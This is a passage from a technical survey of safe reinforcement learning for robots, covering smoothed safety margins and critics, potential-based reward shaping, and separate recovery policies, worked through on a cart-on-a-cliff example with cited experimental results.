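where $\hat z$ is a random point on a straight line between a safe example and a failed one. The first part drives the scores of safe and failed states apart. The second pulls the slope towards a target $\beta$ from both sides, so it penalises flatness as well as steepness, which a Lipschitz limit does not. A further term keeps the sign of the margin in line with the labels.

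On the cart, this could recover the distance to the edge from labels alone. A margin that depends only on $x$ and rises at the rate $\beta$ everywhere must be $\beta x$ plus a constant, and the sign term makes the constant zero. The result is harder to interpret with camera images, because two values of $z$ are close when the model encodes their views similarly, even if the robot could not easily get from one to the other.

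The smoothed margin then serves to train a smallest-margin critic with the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the resulting value function satisfies

$$L_V\le L_m\cdot\max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}\qquad\text{if }\gamma L_f<1.$$

$L_V$ and $L_m$ are the Lipschitz constants of the value and the margin, and $L_f$ is the largest factor by which one time step can multiply the distance between two states under the same action. The proof compares the values of two states a distance $D$ apart. Each value combines the present margin with the smaller of that margin and the best next value. The present margins differ by at most $L_mD$ and the best next values by at most $L_VL_fD$. When the second bound is the larger, $L_V\le(1-\gamma)L_m+\gamma L_fL_V$, and solving for $L_V$ gives the fraction in the bound.

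This condition is strict. At the discount factor of 0.995 that Nakamura and colleagues list, $L_f$ must be below about 1.005. On the cart, with ten steps per unit of time, two states that differ by 1 in speed move 0.1 further apart in position at each step, which makes $L_f$ about 1.05. Their simulated car has about the same $L_f$, because it moves 0.1 units per step in whichever direction it faces. The theorem therefore covers neither vehicle at that discount factor. With $\gamma=0.95$ it covers the cart, but it allows the value function to be 38 times as steep as the margin, while the true figure is about 1.9 at $v=4$. Nakamura and colleagues add that the assumptions may fail in the compressed space and that contacts can make $L_f$ large.

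The theorem gives an upper bound, which shows that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value function. They conclude that a smooth margin is also required, but a steep margin can still produce a flat value function. For example, if the margin jumped among states that all lead to the same, worse failure, the undiscounted value would be the same on both sides of the jump. Their conclusion does hold for yes-or-no margins, because the value can then take only two levels.

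In the car simulation, smoothing reduced the largest step-to-step jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17, averaged over 100 runs. Overall accuracy improved slightly, but the share of failed states classified as safe rose from about 5% to about 7%.

Nakamura and colleagues then used each critic in two ways. A switching filter hands control to a safety policy whenever the proposed action scores too low. A barrier filter chooses the action closest to the proposal that retains most of the current safety score. With the smoothed margin, overrides were on average 45% smaller under the barrier filter than under the switching filter (1.1 versus 2.0). With the ordinary classifier, they were only 13% smaller (1.3 versus 1.5).

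Much of this contrast comes from the switching filter, which made larger overrides with the smoothed margin. The two barrier filters differ only slightly (1.1 against 1.3), and this difference disappeared when the filter had to retain only 70% of the score instead of 95%. Both barrier filters kept the car safe in at least 96% of runs, compared with 41% without a filter.

In the candy-bag experiment, smoothing the margin raised successful lifts from 38% to 80%. With no filter, the policy also succeeded in 38% of trials, and it spilled the candies in the other 62%. The switching filter, which also used the smoothed margin, prevented all of those spills, but the policy stalled instead and the success rate stayed at 38%. A smooth margin was therefore not enough without a filter that could exploit it.

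| Starting arrangement | No filter | Switching, smoothed margin | Barrier, ordinary classifier | Barrier, smoothed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy grasps the bag badly | 0% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Policy grasps it well | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Policy does either | 15% | 5% | 15% | 40% |

Each figure is the share of successful lifts in 20 trials. In the last arrangement, the barrier filter with the smoothed margin sometimes steered the arm into positions unfamiliar to the policy, which then couldn't finish the lift.

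The critic also needed relevant experience, even with smoothing. Half of its training runs came from the task policy and half from the safety policy. When Nakamura and colleagues left out the task policy's runs, the margin was still smooth, but the arm moved erratically and spilled the candies in 20% of trials in a separate lifting test.

### Smoother policies and the loss of sharp reactions

The band-width argument also applies to policies, where limiting how sharply the action can change makes recovery harder. Suppose the cart's braking depends only on its distance from the edge and may change by at most 0.25 per unit. The cart then needs 4 units to go from coasting to full braking. At $v=4$ it takes 10 units to stop instead of 8, and if it starts braking 8 units from the edge, it goes over at a speed of 2. Training could make the cart start braking further from the edge, but it would then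 sometimes brake when it didn't need to.

Smoothing can make a policy less expressive. In Kobayashi's tests, a simulated pendulum had to swing up and then balance, which takes two quite different kinds of action. The policy earned an average return of 650 without smoothing but only 240 with CAPS, which kept it from switching between the two. Kobayashi had not tuned CAPS for the task, so the loss may be exaggerated. His own method, L2C2, compares the policy's actions only within a small box around each observed transition, and it earned 694. On a four-legged robot, though, L2C2 sometimes suppressed exploration enough to delay learning or make it fail. That could be a serious drawback under sparse rewards, where a controller must explore to find any reward.

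L2C2 preserved performance partly because it did little smoothing. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, trace this to three faults:

- The method compares each state with a random nearby one and gives closer pairs more weight. It measures closeness by the component that changed most. With 50 components, the largest of 50 random changes averages 98% of the maximum, so nearly every pair receives the lowest weight.
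- It measures the difference between two action distributions on a scale that ends at 1. When the distributions differ greatly the measure is almost flat, so the penalty has little effect where the policy is least smooth.
- It averages the penalty over all the data, which lets a few very abrupt changes survive.

The revised method, L2C2-v2, corrects the weights, uses a measure with no upper bound, and prioritises the worst cases. It produced smoother actions in all six combinations of two algorithms and three simulated tasks, and better performance in five. However, stronger smoothing steadily reduced the return on a four-legged robot rewarded for speed.

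The timing and direction of the penalty also matter. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep only the first term of CAPS, the one between consecutive states, and increase its weight linearly from zero during training. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls the actions in both towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the average penalty. They expected this to make the policy less sensitive to small errors in the observed state, because nearby states often lead to the same next states, but the bound does not guarantee it. In most of their tests, the policy was about as insensitive to noise as policies trained with several methods that penalise such sensitivity directly.

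Across five tasks and two algorithms, the method reduced a standard measure of shaking by 63.2% on average. Under strong smoothing, a penalty on changes over time preserved much more return than a penalty on differences between neighbouring states. It also seems better to introduce the penalty gradually, so that the controller learns the task before it learns to act smoothly. On the four-legged robot with SAC, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, the return was 3,656 without smoothing, 4,251 with the gradual penalty and 2,572 with the full penalty from the beginning.

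This may not carry over to recovery. When a robot slips, it often needs to change its action sharply from one step to the next, which the penalty discourages. Slips are rare in training, so they add little to the average penalty, but because the same network handles both situations, smoothing its ordinary behaviour may also weaken its response to a slip. Ahn and colleagues also cite earlier reports that a related technique, subtracting a penalty for action changes from the reward, can increase shaking when rewards are sparse.

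He and Nakamura interpret the policy's sensitivity as a change in joint stiffness. In many legged robots, a simple motor controller pulls each joint towards a target angle like a spring of stiffness $k$, and the policy sets the target. For a single joint, the effective stiffness is about $k(1-\alpha J)$, where $J$ is the derivative of the policy's output with respect to the joint angle and $\alpha$ converts that output into an angle. A perfectly smooth policy has $J=0$, so the effective stiffness stays at $k$. The robot then cannot yield to a push more than the spring does or resist it harder, and recovery may require either.

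### Smoother critics and the risk of flattening them

A flat critic can itself cause shaking. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, ask how far the action that a critic rates highest moves when the state changes slightly. At that action the critic's slope is zero. A small change of state alters the slope by up to $M$ per unit, and the preferred action moves until the critic's curvature $c$ has brought the slope back to zero. The sensitivity of the preferred action is therefore at most

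$$\frac{M}{c}.$$

If the critic is nearly flat around its peak, $c$ is small and the preferred action can move a long way.

The same reasoning applies to the critic's errors. If an error adds a false slope of 0.01, the preferred action moves by 0.02 when $c=0.5$ and by 0.5, half the cart's braking range, when $c=0.02$. A distant reward makes these shifts larger because it lowers the curvature but not the critic's errors.

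Lee and colleagues warn that ordinary smoothing can make this worse because it also tends to reduce the curvature. Their method, PAVE, penalises changes in the critic's slope from state to state and adds a separate term that maintains the curvature. The formula assumes that the critic curves downwards in every direction around its peak. Ordinary critics met this condition in only 14–47% of the states visited, compared with 64–100% for critics trained with PAVE, so the bound is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee.

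*POISE* (2026) combines the two quantities in one penalty. Let $u$ be the change in the critic slope $\nabla_aQ$ between one state and the next, with the action held fixed, and let $B$ be the matrix of the critic's downward curvatures. The main part of the penalty is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u^\top|B|^{-1}u\right],$$

where $|B|$ treats upward curvatures as downward ones and keeps all of them away from zero. Near a well-shaped peak, half of $u^\top B^{-1}u$ is approximately the value that the critic expects the robot to lose by repeating its previous best action for one more step.

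With TD3, another common actor-critic algorithm, this reduced the measure of shaking by a factor of 5.9 on average over six simulated tasks, compared with 2.2 for PAVE. The return fell by 11% on a one-legged hopper, rose by 14% on a four-legged robot and did not clearly change on the other four tasks. Penalising the squared movement of the preferred action instead gave even smoother control, but it cut the return on a two-legged walker from 4,503 to 2,583.

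When the cart reaches the last point at which it can stop, coasting for one more step makes stopping impossible, and an accurate critic should reflect the full loss of value. Training with the penalty favours a critic that understates this loss. Such moments are rare in the training data, so the effect on the average is small, but they are the ones that matter for safety.

### Robustness tests and recovery

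None of the experiments described here put a robot in an unsafe state and counted how often it got back. The closest tests disturbed the robot or changed its surroundings:

| Source | What it smooths | Test closest to recovery | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and Yamanaka | Policy | Abrupt commands to a real walking robot | Whether it stayed up |
| Ahn and colleagues | Policy | Sensor noise; reaching with a real arm | Return, shaking, task success |
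| *POISE* | Critic | Noise, delays, each action held for four steps | Return, shaking |
| Chen and colleagues | Critic | Altered mass and friction | Return |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Margin | A policy that often grasps badly | Spills and completed lifts |

The walking robot experiment probably comes closest to showing recovery from an unsafe state. In a test shown on video, Kobayashi and Yamanaka removed the pauses between velocity commands and doubled the sideways speed. The robot with an ordinary policy fell over, while the one trained with L2C2-v2 kept its balance. They don't report the number of trials, and the L2C2-v2 robot may have stayed upright because it never came close to falling.

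Holding each action for four steps makes a controller react late, as it might in an emergency. With the critic from *POISE*, the hopper lost 42% of its return and the walker lost 34%, while every other method tested lost at least 81%. This suggests that a smooth controller can tolerate slow reactions, which is useful but is not the same as being able to react sharply.

Nakamura and colleagues drop the usual requirement that a barrier function improve the score of states outside the safe set. Their guarantee would therefore not cover a robot already outside the set, even with a perfect critic.

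Chen and colleagues' method, which uses a smoother critic, sometimes did worse than plain PPO under extreme conditions. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to bound and to trot, then tested it with 49 combinations of mass and friction. With one penalty weight, the bounding robot scored 14.2 under normal conditions, compared with 11.3 for PPO. In the worst of the most extreme conditions, it scored 3.1, compared with 9.0 for PPO. For trotting at that extreme, the method scored 10.8–12.0 across the four penalty weights, compared with 12.4 for PPO. The method also trains against worst-case states, so these results don't isolate the effect of the smoother critic.

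## Reward shaping

Smoothing can spread out a jump in the critic, but it adds no slope where the critic is flat. Reward shaping instead adds small rewards on the way to the goal, so the controller gets feedback long before it arrives. The best-understood version, potential-based shaping, can speed up learning a great deal and provably leaves the best policy unchanged. But the same proof implies that it doesn't change the exact policy gradient or how steeply a fully trained critic varies with the action.

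### Potential-based shaping

A potential $\Phi(s)$ is a number that the engineer assigns to each state, usually higher for states closer to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each transition from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

For the cart on the cliff top, a natural choice is $\Phi=-d/500$, where $d$ is the number of steps left to the goal. The potential is −1 when the cart is 500 steps away and rises to 0 at the goal.

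To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the shaping rewards over an episode that visits the states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. If the last state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the controller can't influence. Shaping then shifts the return of every policy from $s_0$ by the same amount, which preserves their ranking. In a task that never ends, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero as long as the potential is bounded, a condition that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit.

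Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any transition reward that is not potential-based, other than a rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment. An engineer who knows more about the environment may still find such a reward that leaves the best policy there unchanged.

### Why terminal states need a potential of zero

Overlooking the condition on the last state can make the controller learn to prefer the wrong outcome. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the rewards for entering them become $100+10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so for any $\gamma$ above about 0.10 the controller learns to prefer the state whose original reward is 0.

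A failure state can cause the same trouble. Suppose the cart is two steps from the edge and 500 from the goal, and the engineer uses $\Phi=2-d/500$ everywhere, including at the edge and the goal. Apart from the $-\Phi(s_0)$ term they share, falling is worth about 0.98 and driving to the goal about 0.02, so the best policy is to drive off the cliff. With $\Phi=-d/500$ at the edge, falling would be worth −0.98, a penalty for failure that may be welcome but that the engineer added by accident.

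The potential has to be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. Grześ points out that setting the last shaping reward to zero instead doesn't solve the problem, because the sum of the shaping rewards then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which also depends on what the controller did.

### The cart's shaping rewards

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\Phi=-d/500$, a step towards the goal from 500 steps away gives a reward of $0.99\times(-0.998)+1\approx0.0120$, and a step away from it gives $0.99\times(-1.002)+1\approx0.0080$. The gap of 0.0040 is about 30 times the 0.00013 difference in value between the two moves without shaping. But both rewards are positive, so a controller that happens to try the wrong direction first still receives a positive reward for it.

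Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse these sign errors. A learner that favours the highest-scoring action will repeat an action if the first update raises its score above the initial value. With a critic that starts at zero and no other reward, this happens whenever $F$ is positive. Because of discounting, a continuous negative potential will reward some small steps backwards, and a positive one will punish some small steps forwards. The cart earns a positive reward for a step away whenever its distance exceeds 99 steps.

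Their remedy is to shift the potential of every non-terminal state by a constant,

$$\Phi_b(s)=\Phi(s)+\frac{b}{\gamma-1},$$

which adds $b$ to every shaping reward except the last. For the cart, $b=-0.01$ raises the potential by 1.

| Steps to goal | Step closer, $\Phi=-d/500$ | Step away, $\Phi=-d/500$ | Step closer, $\Phi=1-d/500$ | Step away, $\Phi=1-d/500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0120 | 0.0080 | 0.0020 | −0.0020 |
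| 300 | 0.0080 | 0.0040 | −0.0020 | −0.0060 |
| 10 | 0.0022 | −0.0018 | −0.0078 | −0.0118 |

The shift corrects the signs 500 steps from the goal but introduces a sign error near it. With $\gamma=0.99$, both signs are correct only within 99 steps of the distance at which the potential is zero, so no single shift works for the whole journey. With $\gamma=0.998$, the range grows to 499 steps on either side, which is enough to cover the journey.

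Müller and Kudenko also use potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal. If the potential is proportional to $B^{-d/500}$, the signs are right at every distance when $B$ exceeds $1/\gamma^{500}\approx152$. At that threshold the potential is $\gamma^d$, the optimal value. But if the potential also has to stay below the goal reward of 1, the gap at 500 steps is at most 0.00013, as small as it was without shaping.

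The shift also affects the cart's reward for falling. With $\Phi=-d/500$ and the correct potential of zero at the edge, the step over the edge gives a reward of $0-\Phi(s)\approx1$, as much as reaching the goal. Driving to the goal is still best in the long run, with a discounted return of 1.0066, compared with 1 for falling and 1 for idling forever at 0.01 per step. But a learner with an untrained critic has only the immediate rewards to learn from, which are 1 for falling and 0.012 for a step to safety. With $\Phi=1-d/500$, the reward for falling is about 0. To avoid such misleading rewards when the critic starts at zero, Müller and Kudenko require the potential to stay between 0 and the goal reward.

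In their experiment on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal, a simple learner used the ideal potential, which is the optimal value function. It learned quickly if its scores started at 0, but failed to learn within 100,000 steps if they started at −1 or 1. Choosing the shift $b$ to match the initial scores fixed this in a later test on grids. With a reward of −1 per step, though, the matching shift for scores starting at 0 lowered the potentials by 20, so ending an episode anywhere gave a reward of about 20. Some runs got stuck returning to places where the time limit had cut off an earlier episode.

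In Cart Pole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole, an episode ends when the pole tips too far. Shaping with $b\le0$ sped up learning, but performance stayed close to zero with every positive $b$ tested. A positive $b$ makes the potentials negative, so dropping the pole gives an immediate bonus, which would be about 100 with $b=1$ and a discount factor of 0.99. This bonus probably explains the poor performance. The result shows that a correctly applied, policy-preserving reward can still make a controller keep failing for as long as training lasts in practice.

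### Why the slope and the gradient stay the same

The telescoping sum also holds from any later state and for any policy, good or bad. In a lecture on the work of Ng and colleagues, Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, states the result for the critic:

$$Q'_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-\Phi(s),$$

where $Q'_\pi$ is the critic for the shaped reward. The two critics differ only by an amount that depends on the state, so they have the same slope in the action. If the slope with respect to braking was 0.00007 before shaping, it is 0.00007 afterwards. Ahmed and Begum's hill loss, by contrast, acts on the critic directly and can change its slope.

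Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ changes the expected return from a fixed start $s_0$ from $J$ to $J-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy's parameters $\theta$ don't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, so $\nabla_\theta J$ is unchanged. The exact gradient on the chain of Agarwal and colleagues is below $10^{-11}$, and no potential can raise it.

The cart's 30-fold gap is consistent with this because a step closer to the goal also raises the potential of the next state, which lowers the shaping rewards still to come by the same amount. Later steps cancel the immediate advantage of 0.00396, leaving the original 0.00013. An algorithm that adds up all the rewards to the end of the episode therefore gains nothing from shaping. If the cart fails, its shaped return from any state is $0-\Phi(s)$, whatever it did there.

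Shaping can even make such an algorithm's estimates noisier. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) works this out for episodes of one step, in which the policy update is proportional to $r-\Phi(s)$ instead of $r$. If the potential is positive and more than twice the reward for every action, the variance goes up. This can easily happen when an engineer uses the optimal value as the potential, because a policy early in training earns far less than that. (Subtracting an accurate estimate of the shaped value removes the extra noise.)

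### How shaping still speeds up learning

Most practical algorithms add up the rewards from a few steps and use a critic to estimate the rewards after that. Early in training, this estimate is poor. Over $k$ steps, the shaping rewards sum to $\gamma^k\Phi(s_k)-\Phi(s_0)$, so the potential at $s_k$ helps compensate for the critic's poor estimate. Ten steps towards the goal earn the cart 0.114 in shaping rewards, while ten steps away earn 0.078. Without shaping, both earn 0. *EvIL* (2024) describes shaping as shortening the effective planning horizon.

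The benefit of shaping can also be understood as that of giving the critic good initial values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives only the original reward but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its Q-values. Given the same experience, the two make the same updates, and they behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. A neural network's initial outputs are also hard to set by hand, so shaping remains a practical way to supply the initial values.

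The equivalence also implies that shaping gives every action the same starting guess in a state the controller rarely visits, so the cart still has to try braking at the edge. But trying each action once may be enough to show which is better, whereas without shaping the goal reward must first spread back through 500 steps.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a simulated humanoid, potential-based rewards led to only marginally faster learning than ordinary shaping. However, they were much less sensitive to their scale, which makes them easier to tune.

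### Choosing a potential for recovery

A potential that works well on the usual route may mislead a controller that has left it. A robot wedged in a corner has to back out, but a potential based on distance to the goal penalises this. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) reviews maze experiments with this problem. In one set, rewards based on distance to the goal could trap agents in local optima. In another, by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, the length of the shortest path worked better than simple distance. The shortest path is harder to compute, and it may not have an obvious meaning for a robot that has to regain its balance.

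For the cart, speed matters as well as position. At $x=10$, $v=4$ and ten steps per unit of time, braking at 1 instead of 0.2 for one step leaves the cart only 0.004 units further from the edge, so a potential based on position barely differs between the two actions. The smallest future margin, $x-v^2/2$, differs by 0.32, which is 80 times the difference in position. A margin critic may therefore make a good potential for learning to brake. However, the engineer would have to train it first, and using it would not make the converged task critic any steeper.

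### Shaping without the guarantee

Many engineers reward whatever looks like progress. Klassen recounts the best-known failure, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres, collecting the reward on every lap. Without discounting, a potential-based reward would have cancelled out over each circle. With discounting, every step around a loop can earn a positive reward, as happens with a cart shuttling back and forth 500 steps from its goal, but no policy can gain an advantage this way in the long run.

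Penalizing steps near danger can also make falling the better choice. Suppose the cart loses 0.01 for each step near the edge, and driving out of the danger zone takes 20 steps. Leaving and going on to the goal then has a return of about −0.18, while falling within two steps has a return of −0.02. The best policy is to drive off the edge, unless the engineer also adds a penalty of at least about 0.16 for falling.

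A potential of −0.1 in the danger zone avoids this. The cart loses reward when it enters the zone and gets it back when it leaves, which doesn't change which policy is best. But the potential has to be zero after a fall, so the cart also gets the reward back by falling. Potential-based shaping therefore can't supply a missing penalty for failure. If the original reward gives the cart too little reason to stay on the cliff top, the engineer has to change the task's reward, and the best policy should change with it.

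Language models can now write shaping rewards as code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested such rewards on grid-world tasks, mostly using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and did not require the rewards to be potential-based. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 on every step adds up to nearly 2 over a long episode, so the agent would get less total reward by reaching the goal, which gives a reward of 1.

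In a refinement loop, the model received results from short training runs along with warnings about likely faults, and rewrote its code up to three times. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | Single attempt | After refinement | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
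| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

LavaGap, where the agent has to get past a hazard, is the environment most relevant to safety, and no kind of shaping improved on the sparse reward there. The reward from a single attempt did clearly worse, while the refined and hand-written rewards differed from the sparse reward only within noise.

Much of the benefit of refinement came from better instructions. Wang and colleagues gave the single-attempt models a full description of the environment and the same general warnings. Haiku then averaged 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8, and a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached 99.5%. With these instructions, refinement changed average success rates by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points across three models and two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

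### Potentials from vision-language models

Engineers can keep the guarantee and still let a model supply the knowledge. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko show a vision-language model pairs of camera images and ask which is closer to the goal. They train a network $r_\psi$ to predict these preferences and use

$$\Phi(s)=0.9\,\sigma\bigl(r_\psi(s)\bigr),$$

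where $\sigma$ squeezes the output into the range from 0 to 1. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward, and terminal states have a potential of zero. The network goes on learning during training, which changes the potential, but the guarantee also covers potentials that change over time.

The labels were often wrong. On seven simulated robot-arm tasks, the models chose correctly in 48–75% of comparisons, while always choosing the same image would score 49.5%. Potential-based shaping still sped up learning on the five tasks with better-than-chance labels and helped slightly on the other two. Adding the preference network's output directly to the sparse reward, with the same kind of labels, interfered with learning on three of those five tasks.

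Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with an artificial labeller of known accuracy on a door-opening task, with 20 runs for each setting. More accurate labels led to faster learning. Even when every label was wrong, the controller learned more slowly at first than with the sparse reward alone but eventually did better. They suggest that shaping made exploration more efficient. Wiewiora's result may explain this, since a positive potential is equivalent to starting with high scores, which encourage a learner to explore. Beating the sparse reward is therefore weak evidence that a potential contains useful knowledge about the task.

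### Shaping that depends on the action

A potential $\Phi(s,a)$ that also depends on the action could directly favour braking. It changes the critic slope because the shaped critic becomes $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s,a)$. But *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the controller has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before choosing an action, or it may no longer choose the best one. Adding it back restores the original slope.

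Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, take a different approach called ADOPS. They start with any shaping reward $F$ and train separate critics for the task reward and the shaping reward, marked $E$ and $I$ below. For each action, they compute

$$\Omega=\bigl(V_E(s)+V_I(s)\bigr)-\bigl(Q_E(s,a)+F+\gamma V_I(s')\bigr),$$

the amount by which its total score falls short of the policy's average. If the action is worse than average for the task alone but $\Omega$ is not positive, the algorithm lowers the shaping reward until the total is also below average. If the action is at least average for the task but $\Omega$ is positive, it raises the reward to close the gap. Otherwise it leaves the reward alone. Actions can therefore differ in how much shaping reward they lead to, which a state potential doesn't allow.

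They tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, using a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar states as $F$. Earlier methods that preserve the best policy did worse than the plain bonus:

- One subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode and never scored a point. To cancel the early bonuses despite discounting, it has to divide by $\gamma^{N-1}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 steps, that multiplies the final penalty by about 23,000.
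- Another cancels each bonus after a short delay. It scored significantly less than the plain bonus.
- A third fades the bonus out by the middle of training. It started well, but its scores fell as the bonus disappeared.

All three versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than the plain bonus over 20 runs each. The improvement was statistically significant for the best version, which phases the correction in gradually ($p=0.038$), but not after adjusting for having tried three versions.

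The guarantee depends on accurate critics. On the cart, the task scores for moving towards and away from the goal at 500 steps differ by only 0.00013, so a small error in the task critic could make ADOPS reward the wrong action. Phasing in the correction gives the critics time to improve, but they may never become accurate enough in dangerous states that the controller rarely visits.

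## Safe exploration and separate recovery policies

Smoothing and shaping don't give a controller experience of states it never visits, and safe training keeps it out of the states it needs to practice recovering from. The controller has to explore widely to find a sparse reward, but keeping it safe means restricting where it goes. The cart on the cliff top, for example, has to find a goal 500 steps away, and it will probably go over the edge many times first. A supervisor that never let it move fast near the edge would prevent the falls, but then the cart would never learn that full braking saves it at $x=10$, $v=4$.

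Many engineers handle this conflict by having a separate recovery policy take over in dangerous states. Training becomes much safer if that policy works. However, its interventions change what the task policy learns, and the recovery policy also has to learn from failures, whether its own or another agent's.

### Failures collected in advance

Thananjeyan and colleagues developed an approach that later methods follow or criticise. Before the robot starts on its task, they collect examples of failure under controlled conditions. In navigation tasks, they place the robot in various spots and drive it towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a gripper has to pull one block out from among others, they guide it towards the block and add noise to its last movements, so that it is likely to knock something over. They use these examples, none of which has to show a success, to train the risk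 critic and a first version of the recovery policy.

During task training, the recovery policy takes over whenever the proposed action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The algorithm records the task policy's proposal as if the robot had executed it. If the cart's task policy proposes braking at 0.2 and the recovery policy brakes at 1, the task policy's training data pair 0.2 with the result of braking at 1. The task policy therefore learns as if the recovery policy were part of the environment. Without this relabelling, it would not learn the consequences of its own proposals and might keep making the same unsafe ones. In tests on the block task, a robot trained without relabelling rarely succeeded.

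Relabelling can keep the task policy from learning to recover, because all rejected proposals in a state lead to the same outcome and an accurate task critic gives them the same score. Suppose the supervisor rejects any braking below 0.8 at $x=8.5$, $v=4$. The critic then scores all braking values from 0 up to 0.8 equally, however close the goal is. Nothing trains the task policy to brake there, so if engineers later remove the recovery policy, the cart may well go over the edge.

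Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method with five others that train a single policy for both the task and safety, for example by subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward. They counted successes and violations throughout training, added 1 to each count, and divided successes by violations. In six simulated tasks with ten runs each, their method's ratio was 2–20 times that of the next best method. It was about 3 times as high over three runs on a surgical robot that had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles.

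The ratio is very sensitive when violations are rare. With 100 successes, one violation gives a ratio of 50.5 and four give 20.2, so three more violations reduce it by a factor of 2.5. The separate counts for the block task are more convincing, because the new method had both the most successes and the fewest violations on that task.

That result depended on the kind of recovery policy. One version learned by following the critic's gradient towards lower scores. The other used a learned model of the robot's surroundings to plan actions that would minimise the critic's score. Both did well at navigation, but only the planner did clearly better than earlier methods on the block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. The same difference would be expected if the critic's scores were more accurate than its gradients.

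Performance was much worse without the failures collected in advance, but fell only a little when the critic and the recovery policy stopped learning after this first stage. On the block task, 1,000 recorded transitions worked about as well as 20,000. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the critic had usually detected the danger, though perhaps too late.

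None of this helps a controller find a rare reward. In some tasks where exploration was difficult, Thananjeyan and colleagues also gave demonstrations to the task policy.

An earlier method by Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) trains a reset policy alongside the task policy. The reset policy takes over when its value function predicts that the robot could not return to its starting conditions. The task policy therefore learns only behaviour that the robot can undo. But both policies start out untrained, so the predictions are least reliable early on, when the robot's behaviour is most erratic.

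### When the two policies disagree

The task policy and the recovery policy can move an agent in opposite directions. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a robot whose target lies behind an obstacle. The task policy drives the robot forward until the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The recovery policy then drives it back until the risk falls and the task policy takes over again. The robot can repeat this cycle without ever going round the obstacle, which sometimes happened even after both policies had finished learning.

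Wang and colleagues add an auxiliary reward for proposing actions similar to the recovery policy's:

$$b(s,a)=\alpha\,f\bigl(Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\bigr)\;a\cdot a_{\text{rec}}.$$

Here $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery action, $\alpha$ sets the size of the reward, and $f$ rises smoothly from about 0 at low risk to about 1 at high risk. The dot product is positive when the two actions point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. Where $f$ is close to 1, the gradient of the reward with respect to the proposed action is about $\alpha\,a_{\text{rec}}$. This gives the task critic a gradient across the rejected proposals, which would otherwise all score the same.

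They tested the idea in one simulated navigation environment, with two choices of $f$. To find out what the task policies had learned, they switched the recovery policy off after training and averaged ten runs:

| Training method | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Recovery policy | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| With auxiliary reward, sigmoid $f$ | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| With auxiliary reward, Gaussian $f$ | 22.6 | 5.8 |

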